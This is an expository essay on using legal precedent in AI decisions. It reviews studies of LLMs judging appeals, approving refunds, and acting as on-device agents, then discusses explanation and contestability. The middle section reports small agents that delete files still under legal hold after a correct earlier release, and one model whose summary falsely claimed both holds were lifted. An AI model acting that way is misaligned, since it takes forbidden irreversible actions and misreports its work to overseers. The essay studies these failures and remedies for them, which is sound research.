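| Food safety | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| Construction safety | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Content on social media | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| Advertising | 74.9 | 77.3 |

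The scores for food safety, social media and advertising varied between runs by more than these gains, so only the improvement for construction is clear. The program used the past cases when choosing which objects and relations to look for in an image. The cases could therefore help it describe the situation, but the written rule still determined what followed from that description. Kim and colleagues see past cases as a way to handle judgments that the rules leave out. They consider it a limitation that their main system draws conclusions only from explicit rules, and they would keep this rule-based reasoning and add reasoning from precedent.

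### A model in the role of a judge

A model might also follow precedent more faithfully than people do. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested this by giving GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. The participant decides an appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differ in whether they portray the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision is consistent with precedent. The case is adapted from a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had the model Claude draft.

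Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded the same way, while the professional judges were influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked. They conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist judge, one who applies the law as stated and ignores other considerations.

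GPT-4o did better than the judges if their only job was to follow precedent. But experienced judges may have learned when a rule produces an unjust result, which is the problem Aristotle wanted equity to correct. The experiment does not show whether the judges were trying to avoid an unjust result or were biased towards a defendant they liked. It also tested only one case and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones.

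The result also does not show that GPT-4o reasons from precedent as a lawyer should. A model that copied the outcome of any similar past case would be strongly affected by precedent too. To distinguish such copying from legal reasoning, an experimenter has to vary the facts and outcomes of the past cases separately.

### Separating the facts from the decision

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, did this for requests such as refunds and insurance claims. They paraphrased nine real policies and wrote 310 requests that the policies did not clearly settle. They kept the 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some of four attempts and denied on others. For each of these, they wrote six near-copies with a few details changed. The policy supported approving three of the copies and denying the other three.

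One customer wants a refund for a video game because an update removed the feature that let friends play together. She bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees a refund to anyone who has played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. In the three near-copies of this case that can be approved, the customer has played for between 40 and 90 minutes. In those that can be denied, the customer is banned for cheating, has played for 120 hours, or wants a refund for a kind of purchase that the policy excludes.

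Given the three deniable cases, each recorded as denied, DeepSeek never approved the request in six attempts. It approved the request all six times when Yao and colleagues changed only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve".

Across all 65 requests, this change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points. It raised the rate of a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 32.7 points. Yao and colleagues tested a third model, Claude Haiku 5.5, only on policies they had invented, and its approval rate rose by 30.9 points.

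The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect from the recorded decisions. When Yao and colleagues left out the decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 percentage points less often next to approvable cases than next to deniable ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna approved them 21.0 points less often. A possible reason is that a customer who has played for three hours looks worse beside three customers who stayed within the two-hour limit.

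The full results for DeepSeek give the percentage of requests it approved. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded decisions | Approvable past cases | Deniable past cases |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

At first sight, DeepSeek seems to reason well from precedent, because its highest and lowest approval rates occur exactly where the a fortiori model forces an outcome. If the company gave a refund to a customer with a ban for cheating, it should give one to an otherwise identical customer without a ban. So when the deniable cases are recorded as approved, the a fortiori model forces approval, provided that the changed details only made those cases weaker. When the approvable cases are recorded as denied, it forces denial, because stronger requests than the current one have failed. The other two combinations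 leave the decision free.

The middle row shows that DeepSeek was probably doing something simpler than a fortiori reasoning. A past case without a decision does not rank any reasons, so in a semantics of precedent it cannot affect the outcome. Yet approvable cases without decisions lowered DeepSeek's approval rate to 33.1%, about 22 points below its rate with no past cases. The gap between the two columns is also similar in every row, at 29.5, 26.1 and 23.1 points. DeepSeek seems to have compared the request with the past facts in much the same way whatever the decision was, and separately tended to follow the recorded decision. Together, these two tendencies produce the same pattern as a fortiori reasoning would.

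Comparing a request with the facts of past cases did not seem to help the model notice real weaknesses in the request. Three people judged 40 of the 65 requests from the written policies alone. Replacing deniable cases with approvable ones lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.6 points for requests that these people would approve, and by 23.3 points for those they would deny. If the approvable cases had exposed real weaknesses, they should mainly have lowered approval for requests that the people would deny. Instead, they also moved some decisions away from the human answer.

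Suppose the robot read about three other children of Emma's age who had all eaten their dinner, but wasn't told whether they were allowed to stay up. Those records shouldn't affect its decision about Emma, but a model like DeepSeek might become more likely to send her to bed because her unfinished dinner now stands out.

DeepSeek did respond to whether a past case was relevant. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues replaced the near-copies of each request with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions then moved the approval rate by only 9 points, compared with 43 for near-copies of the request itself. A lawyer would want roughly this result, since the reason for a decision about one kind of request often doesn't apply to another. The effect of the facts fell much less, from 29 points to 22.

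Where a policy leaves something to discretion, following past decisions is a sensible way to treat customers consistently, so it is not necessarily a mistake for a recorded decision to change the outcome. But the record may be wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore tested a safeguard in which a model first decides each past case again from its facts, and its answer replaces the stored decision. When they reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random, DeepSeek's answers moved 18.3 points toward the errors. With the safeguard, they moved less than 10 points in every version tested. But the checking model made mistakes of its own, and the safeguard fell short of its target on the measure they had planned to use, which counts those mistakes.

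A refund company may reasonably want this kind of check. In the household, the robot would decide Emma's first night again and replace Jo's answer with its own if they differed. That would correct a slip in the records, but it would also overrule Jo when the two simply disagreed. The robot could instead report the difference and leave Jo's decision in place until she had reviewed it.

These results apply mainly to close calls. The requests outside the original 65 were mostly ones that DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. Changing the recorded decisions moved its approval rate on them by 4 points, which narrowly failed the test that Yao and colleagues had set in advance. But the recorded decisions in that run were about near-copies of other requests, so the run does not show how decisions about near-copies of a clear request would affect the answer. Letting DeepSeek reason before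 answering reduced the effect of the recorded decisions but did not remove it. On the invented policies, the effect fell from 55.1 points to 37.5.

### A correct decision followed by a wrong one

Recorded decisions can also mislead a model even when all of them are correct. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model elsewhere. Such a model may be the last check before someone's file is deleted or their money is paid out.

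In one example, the small model is clearing out old files. Some are under a legal hold, meaning the owner must keep them because of a legal dispute. The model reaches a file whose hold the lawyers have lifted, and correctly deletes it. Four files later it reaches one whose hold is still active, and deletes that too. When the earlier file is instead one that was never under a hold, the same model stops at the held file and asks the user what to do.

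Tian and colleagues generated many pairs of sessions that differed only in this earlier item. The sessions involved old files, refunds that needed a manager's approval, and software components that were still in use. They tested 13 open-weight models from nine developers, each small enough to run on a single graphics card. The safe rate is the percentage of sessions in which the model did not act on the restricted item.

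| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a correct release |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The safe rate fell in all 13 models, but the falls in Seed-OSS-36B and Gemma-4-E4B were small enough to be due to chance. The figures are for the settings where each model showed the largest effect, so other settings may be safer. The instructions also did not state the rule about restricted items, so the models had to infer it from what they could see about each item. Most of the tests used models that answered without reasoning first, but Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in four models that did reason, on a separate set of telephone-company tasks.

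In the reason model, this is a failure to distinguish the second file from the first. Suppose being out of date is a factor for deleting a file, and an active hold is a factor against. The first file was out of date and no longer had an active hold, so the decision to delete it did not establish that being out of date outweighs an active hold. The second file has an active hold, so the precedent does not require deleting it, and the rule about legal holds forbids doing so.

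The household could have the same problem. Suppose Emma's teacher sets homework and then cancels it, and the robot rightly lets her stay up. The next child to ask has homework that nobody has cancelled. A robot that made the same kind of mistake would let that child stay up too, because both children are nine or over and have homework in their bags.

To find out what went wrong, Tian and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier actions. When they changed it to show that the model had skipped the first file, the model became more likely to skip the restricted one too. The same change to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. So the models were largely copying what they had done with the similar item.

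The models had the information that the item was restricted but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the two Qwen models from the table, a simple classifier could tell restricted items from ordinary ones using the model's internal states, and it worked equally well after a correct release. Yet when Tian and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models they asked described the restricted item as allowed. One model wrote in its closing summary that the lawyers had released the files with legal holds, although they had released only one of the two.

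When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's status beside it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared in every model they tested. This identifies the source of the problem but is not much of a remedy, because the status gives the model the answer. A system with a reliable record of which files are restricted could block their deletion without using a model.

Retraining worked better. Each training session contained, in varying order, an item whose restriction had been lifted and a similar one that was still restricted. The models learned from the decisions of Qwen3.8-27B, which usually treats the two items correctly. Afterwards, all eleven retrained models had a safe rate of at least 99.9% on new examples of the same tasks. They still released the permitted items at least as often as before, so they were not simply refusing everything. On two kinds of task not included in the training, retraining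 helped most of the models but did not reliably remove the effect in two of them.

When the training sessions left out the correctly released item, the two Qwen models improved less, and a third model, granite-4.2-8B, became less safe than it had been before. The models apparently needed examples where a precedent applied in order to learn when it does not. Law students learn to distinguish cases in a similar way, by comparing a decided case with one that looks like it but should be decided differently.

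Another remedy is to ask the model about each item again in a fresh session, where it cannot see its earlier decisions. This removed the effect in six of the seven models Tian and colleagues tried it on, but it adds a step to every release, and the models interrupted the user more often. A household robot could get the same benefit if its language model only identified the factors, without seeing earlier evenings, and an ordinary program compared them with past cases. If the model correctly recorded that the second child's homework was unfinished, the program would not treat her evening like Emma's.

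A robot that relies on the language model for the whole decision would be harder to correct. After it wrongly let the second child stay up, the parents could search its earlier decisions for the one that misled it, but they would find that each was right.

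## Transparency and the means of contesting a decision

To get a wrong decision corrected, Max needs to know why the robot made it and have someone who can change it. A decision is transparent if the people it affects can find out and understand which facts, precedents and reasons produced it. It is contestable if an affected person can challenge it on stated grounds before someone who can change it.

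A decision can be transparent without being contestable, or the reverse. Suppose the robot explains exactly why Max must go to bed, but his parents refuse to hear complaints. The decision is transparent, but Max can't contest it. Suppose instead that the robot gives no reasons, but Jack hears every complaint when he gets home. The decision is contestable because Max can tell Jack that he had finished his homework, although he had to guess that homework was the problem.

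Some definitions link contestability to transparency. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) treats understanding how and why the system decided as a precondition for using that right. An explanation makes a challenge better informed, but it doesn't help Max if nobody will consider his challenge.

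The explanation also has to be the right kind. The robot could tell Max that he would have been allowed to stay up if he had finished his homework. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It is useful for what Huang and Grote call recourse, which means getting a different decision next time, but it doesn't show whether tonight's decision was wrong.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that counterfactuals and similar explanations can show at most that a model makes errors somewhere near a person's case. As grounds for overturning the decision itself, they look for evidence that counts against it by the decision-maker's own standards, such as a false entry in the record. Precedents make some of those standards explicit by showing how the decision-maker ranked the reasons in earlier cases.

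### What the robot can tell Max

On Sunday, Max has done his chores and eaten his dinner but has not finished his homework. With only Jo's and Jack's original decisions in its memory, the robot must refuse him. It could explain this as follows:

> You have to go to bed because your homework is unfinished. Jack refused to let you stay up for that reason before. You were over nine and had done your chores that night too, so you have nothing in your favour now that you didn't have then. You have eaten your dinner this time, but Jack's reason was the homework. Jo let Emma stay up, but Emma had no unfinished homework.

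The explanation gives the precedent and its reason, then shows that no difference between the cases allows the robot to depart from it. The sentence about dinner answers the objection Max is most likely to make, though it isn't needed to prove that the robot must refuse. A program can produce this explanation from the same comparisons it used to reach the decision.

### Four grounds for a challenge

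Max can challenge the refusal in four ways, which need different information and different powers to put right.

| Ground | What Max needs | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts were wrong | the recorded facts, and evidence against them | anyone the parents trust to check |
| A factor was wrongly ascribed | the factor's meaning and any earlier rulings on it | someone allowed to interpret the list of factors |
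| A difference justifies distinguishing | the facts of the precedent and its reason | the robot, if the difference is already on its list; otherwise a parent |
| The precedent should be overruled | the reason for the precedent, and an argument against it | a parent |

Suppose the robot saw an open maths book and recorded Max's homework as unfinished, but he had finished it at lunchtime. Once someone corrects the record, nothing counts against him, and Jo's decision requires the robot to give him permission. Correcting a mistake does not always change the decision. If the robot had also wrongly recorded his chores as undone, correcting only that entry would leave the refusal in place.

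Next, suppose Max has done everything except a bonus question his teacher marked optional. He and the robot agree on the facts but disagree about whether his homework is "unfinished". If Jack rules that optional work doesn't count, Max may stay up.

Max can't use his finished dinner to distinguish Sunday from the night Jack refused to let him stay up. He has a better argument on Tuesday, when there is an eclipse. If a parent accepts the eclipse as a factor in favor of staying up, precedent requires neither outcome, so the parent has to make a new decision, which could still be no.

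Finally, Max may accept that the robot followed Jack's decision but argue that Jack was wrong to send him to bed over ten minutes of homework. If Jack withdraws that decision, Sunday becomes free. Jo's decision doesn't force permission, because Emma had no unfinished homework, so Jack still has to decide whether Max's age outweighs his unfinished homework. Challenges to the facts or factors can guarantee Max permission, while the other two only reopen the question.

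*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) turns objections like these into standard questions. When someone cites a precedent, the other side can ask whether a factor is present, whether the description has left out a factor that weakens the argument, whether the two cases differ in a way that matters, and whether another precedent went the other way.

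### Citing, distinguishing and replying

A program can arrange these moves as a dialogue. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) describes a dialogue between a proponent, who defends an outcome, and an opponent, who attacks it. The proponent starts by citing a past case with the same outcome, choosing one whose relevant differences from the new case cannot be reduced by citing another. The opponent can then distinguish that case or cite one with the opposite outcome.

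The proponent has two main replies to a distinction. One is substitution, which means arguing that another factor plays the same role as the missing one. The other is cancellation, which means arguing that a second difference makes up for the first.

In their example, a company sues over a trade secret. The defendant bribed one of the company's employees. The company had taken security measures, but it had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and others could have reverse-engineered the product. The proponent cites an earlier case in which the defendant deceived the plaintiff and lost. The opponent objects that there was no deception this time, and that nobody could have reverse-engineered the product in the earlier case.

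The proponent replies that bribery is also a dishonest way to get a secret. The information in the earlier case had been available elsewhere, which is much like being open to reverse engineering. If we accept both substitutions, the earlier case would have exactly the new facts and force a win for the company. The dialogue therefore shows what someone has to accept to justify the decision.

The same method can be used on Monday, when the seven-year-old cousin has done her chores but not finished her dinner. Precedent leaves the robot free to decide either way. Suppose it lets her stay up, citing Emma's case, and the opponent objects that Emma was nine. Prakken and Ratsma's method compares all the factors, as the a fortiori model does, and the cousin has no advantage over Emma that could make up for her age, so the robot can only reply that the difference doesn't matter.

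If the robot refuses the cousin instead, it can cite Max's case. An opponent can object that Max had unfinished homework and the cousin doesn't. The robot can reply that Max was also over nine and the cousin isn't, so she lacks one of his reasons for going to bed but also one of his reasons for staying up. This is at least an argument, although her parents might not accept it.

Prakken and Ratsma allow the empty reply that a difference doesn't matter, so the proponent can defend any outcome that has some past case to cite, even one that precedent excludes. Winning the dialogue therefore doesn't show that the decision was right. Max should look for the weakest reply, where a challenge is most likely to succeed.

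Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, objects that the dialogue leaves too much of this work to the reader. In the trade-secret example, the proponent could also have tried to cancel the lack of deception by pointing out that the information was not available elsewhere. Someone who knows the law can see that bribery is the better reply, but the dialogue lists both. Bench-Capon would group the factors by legal issue. Nobody disputes that bribery is an improper way to get a secret, so this grouping would remove that part of the argument.

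### Dispute trees

The method that starts with a default outcome and lets more specific cases attack less specific ones produces another kind of dialogue. In *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, Čyras, Satoh and Toni explain the method's answers with dispute trees, which set out the objections to the default and the replies to them.

Bob wants to rent out a small room with its own bathroom, in an open-plan flat in a building with a gym. The default is that £800 to £900 a month is a reasonable price. The objection is a past case in which a small room went for less, and the reply is another in which a small room with its own bathroom went for a price within the range. No past case defeats this reply, so the default stands. If another small room with its own bathroom in an open-plan flat had fallen outside the range, that case would defeat the reply, and the method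 would reject the default price for Bob's room.

Bob can see which past rooms determined the answer. But the tree doesn't include the gym, because no past room had one. If he thinks a gym justifies a higher price, he has to notice the omission himself, just as Max has to bring up the eclipse.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, tested the method on records of 6,172 American defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. The method was right about 66.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions. Their repaired version of the method needed about 8 nodes (stored cases or steps in the tree) on average, while the decision tree needed 143.

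For a single defendant, however, the explanations were about the same length, roughly six nodes each. The original version of the method used about twelve. Paulino-Passos and Toni measured readability by size and left user tests for later. A short explanation may still be hard to understand, and neither method predicted reoffending well enough for a defendant to trust it.

Prakken and Ratsma didn't test their explanations on users. They cite a study suggesting that people may see decisions as less just when the explanation relies on past cases. They point out that this could be because people understand such explanations better. If so, a lower opinion of the decision might be a sign that the explanation is working.

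### Precedents attached after the decision

A dispute tree is part of the calculation that produced the answer. Prakken and Ratsma designed their dialogue for a different situation, in which a machine-learning model has already made a prediction and nobody can see how. Their program treats the model's training data as precedents and looks for cases that support the prediction. They acknowledge that the argument the program finds may be completely different from the way the model works.

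An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. A working group in the seminar report by Ciabattoni and colleagues distinguished this kind of explanation from justification, which is an argument, found afterwards, that the decision was reasonable. Precedents attached to a decision provide a justification.

Prakken and Ratsma's own tests show how easily a program can find one. They used data on mushrooms, on customers of a telephone company and on applicants to a master's programme. For the last two, they checked how often a past case supported a model's prediction with no relevant differences at all:

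| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers, all 7,032 | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Telephone customers, sample of 500 | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| University applicants, all 500 | 95.1% | 68.8% |

In the full customer data, a wrong prediction was almost as likely as a correct one to have a seemingly perfect precedent. That case base was large and very inconsistent. For about half of the customers, someone with a stronger case had the opposite outcome. A program that searches only for supporting precedents will usually find them in that case base, so it should also report any precedents that force the opposite outcome.

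Suppose a language model sends Max to bed because he looks tired, and a program then attaches Jack's decision about homework as the justification. The model's decision is correct, since precedent forces it. But if Max proves that his homework is finished, the model may still send him to bed, because homework was never the cause. Running the model again with the corrected fact would reveal this.

Faithfulness matters even more on free evenings, because precedent then permits either outcome. If the model sends the cousin to bed because it favours boys, the program can cite her unfinished dinner without contradicting precedent. Her parents could discover the bias only by comparing many decisions or finding out what the model actually responded to.

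The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions should come from models that people can interpret directly, rather than from opaque models explained afterwards. Prakken and Ratsma reply that researchers should develop and test both approaches. If an ordinary program compares the cases, its explanation describes the steps it took, but a language model may still have chosen the factors. Kolt and colleagues warn that current methods for explaining language models, including reading their written reasoning, are often unreliable. The robot should therefore keep the evidence for each factor, such as a photograph of the open maths book, so that Max can dispute the factor without knowing how the model recognised it.

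Kolt and colleagues also describe a useful rule from American administrative law, under which the legality of a decision depends on the reasons the agency gave for it. The parents could adopt a similar rule. If Max rebuts the robot's stated reason, the refusal is void, and the robot may not defend it by finding another precedent. It would have to make a new decision, which Max could also challenge.

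### Who keeps the record and who hears the appeal

This approach depends on people and procedures outside the program. The household first needs a case base that everyone affected can inspect, with every version kept. A new precedent may force a decision that the robot was free to make either way last week, and the list of factors may also have grown. To judge whether the robot followed precedent on Sunday, a reviewer needs the past decisions and factors it had that day.

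The reviewer must also be able to change the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. Jack could fairly check whether Max had finished the homework. He is less impartial about whether his own earlier decision was a mistake, so Jo should probably take part in that review.

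An appeal about bedtime also has to be quick. If Jack rules in Max's favour the next morning, Max has still missed the eclipse. The ruling can only help him or another child later, so the robot should try to reach a parent before the event is over.

A successful challenge should change the system as well as the individual decision. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a contestable system must be able to revise its decision-making when a challenge exposes a fault. If the robot still treats optional questions as unfinished homework after a successful appeal, every child will have to appeal separately, and those who don't know they can appeal will go to bed without challenging the decision.

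A rule must also determine which rulings become precedents. If a reviewer only corrects a fact, no new precedent is needed, but a ruling on what "unfinished" means or on how much an eclipse matters should guide later decisions. The reviewer should say which kind of ruling it is, and the record should show who had the authority to make it.

The question of authority is more serious when a company runs the robot. Kolt and colleagues argue that law can guide AI systems with a legitimacy that company-written specifications lack, because in a democracy the law comes from public institutions that are meant to be open and accountable. A company doesn't gain that legitimacy by collecting its own decisions and calling them precedents. If the company picks the cases, writes the list of factors and appoints the reviewers, users have little more control than they would over a written rulebook.

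Meta's Oversight Board shows how an appeal body can use precedent outside the courts. It reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram and publishes its rulings with reasons. Under Meta's 2019 charter for the Board, earlier rulings have precedential value, and the Board should treat them as highly persuasive when a new case closely resembles them. This constraint is weaker than the reason model's, because the Board can depart from a persuasive ruling without identifying a relevant difference.

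Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so could break the law. But Meta may reject the Board's policy recommendations, so a user can get a post restored while the policy that removed it stays the same. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, citing the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, warns that an oversight body's dependence on the firm that authorised it can limit its independence, its access to data and what happens after it rules.

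### A public record that nobody can read

Publishing ten thousand decisions may satisfy a formal demand for transparency while leaving Max no better informed. He can't read them all, and he may not know what to look for.

Part of the answer is that he doesn't need to. A single precedent is enough to force an outcome, so the robot can show him that precedent and the differences that matter. Grouping the factors by issue makes the explanation shorter. The program can also omit a precedent from the readers' version if another precedent already covers every outcome it forces.

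Max could ask questions instead of reading. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on a model. If the semantics of precedent is exact, each test takes only one pass through the case base. So Max could ask what would happen if his homework were finished or if he were eight, and see which precedent produced each answer.

But challenging one precedent isn't always enough to change a decision. In Prakken and Ratsma's full data sets, the average case had between 77 and 106 equally good precedents to cite, and in most cases these had no relevant differences from the new case. If Max persuaded Jack to overrule one such decision, dozens of others might still force the same refusal. The robot should therefore tell Max how many precedents support the refusal and group those that rest on the same reason, so that a parent can reconsider them together.

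Max also has to trust that the robot hasn't left out a precedent that would help him. Only someone who can search the whole case base can check this. Most people rely on lawyers to do this with court decisions. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) includes third parties among those who may challenge an algorithmic decision, so a consumer group or an independent auditor could search a company's case base on behalf of many families. The company would have to publish the whole case base for them to do this, including the decisions that its robots never cite.
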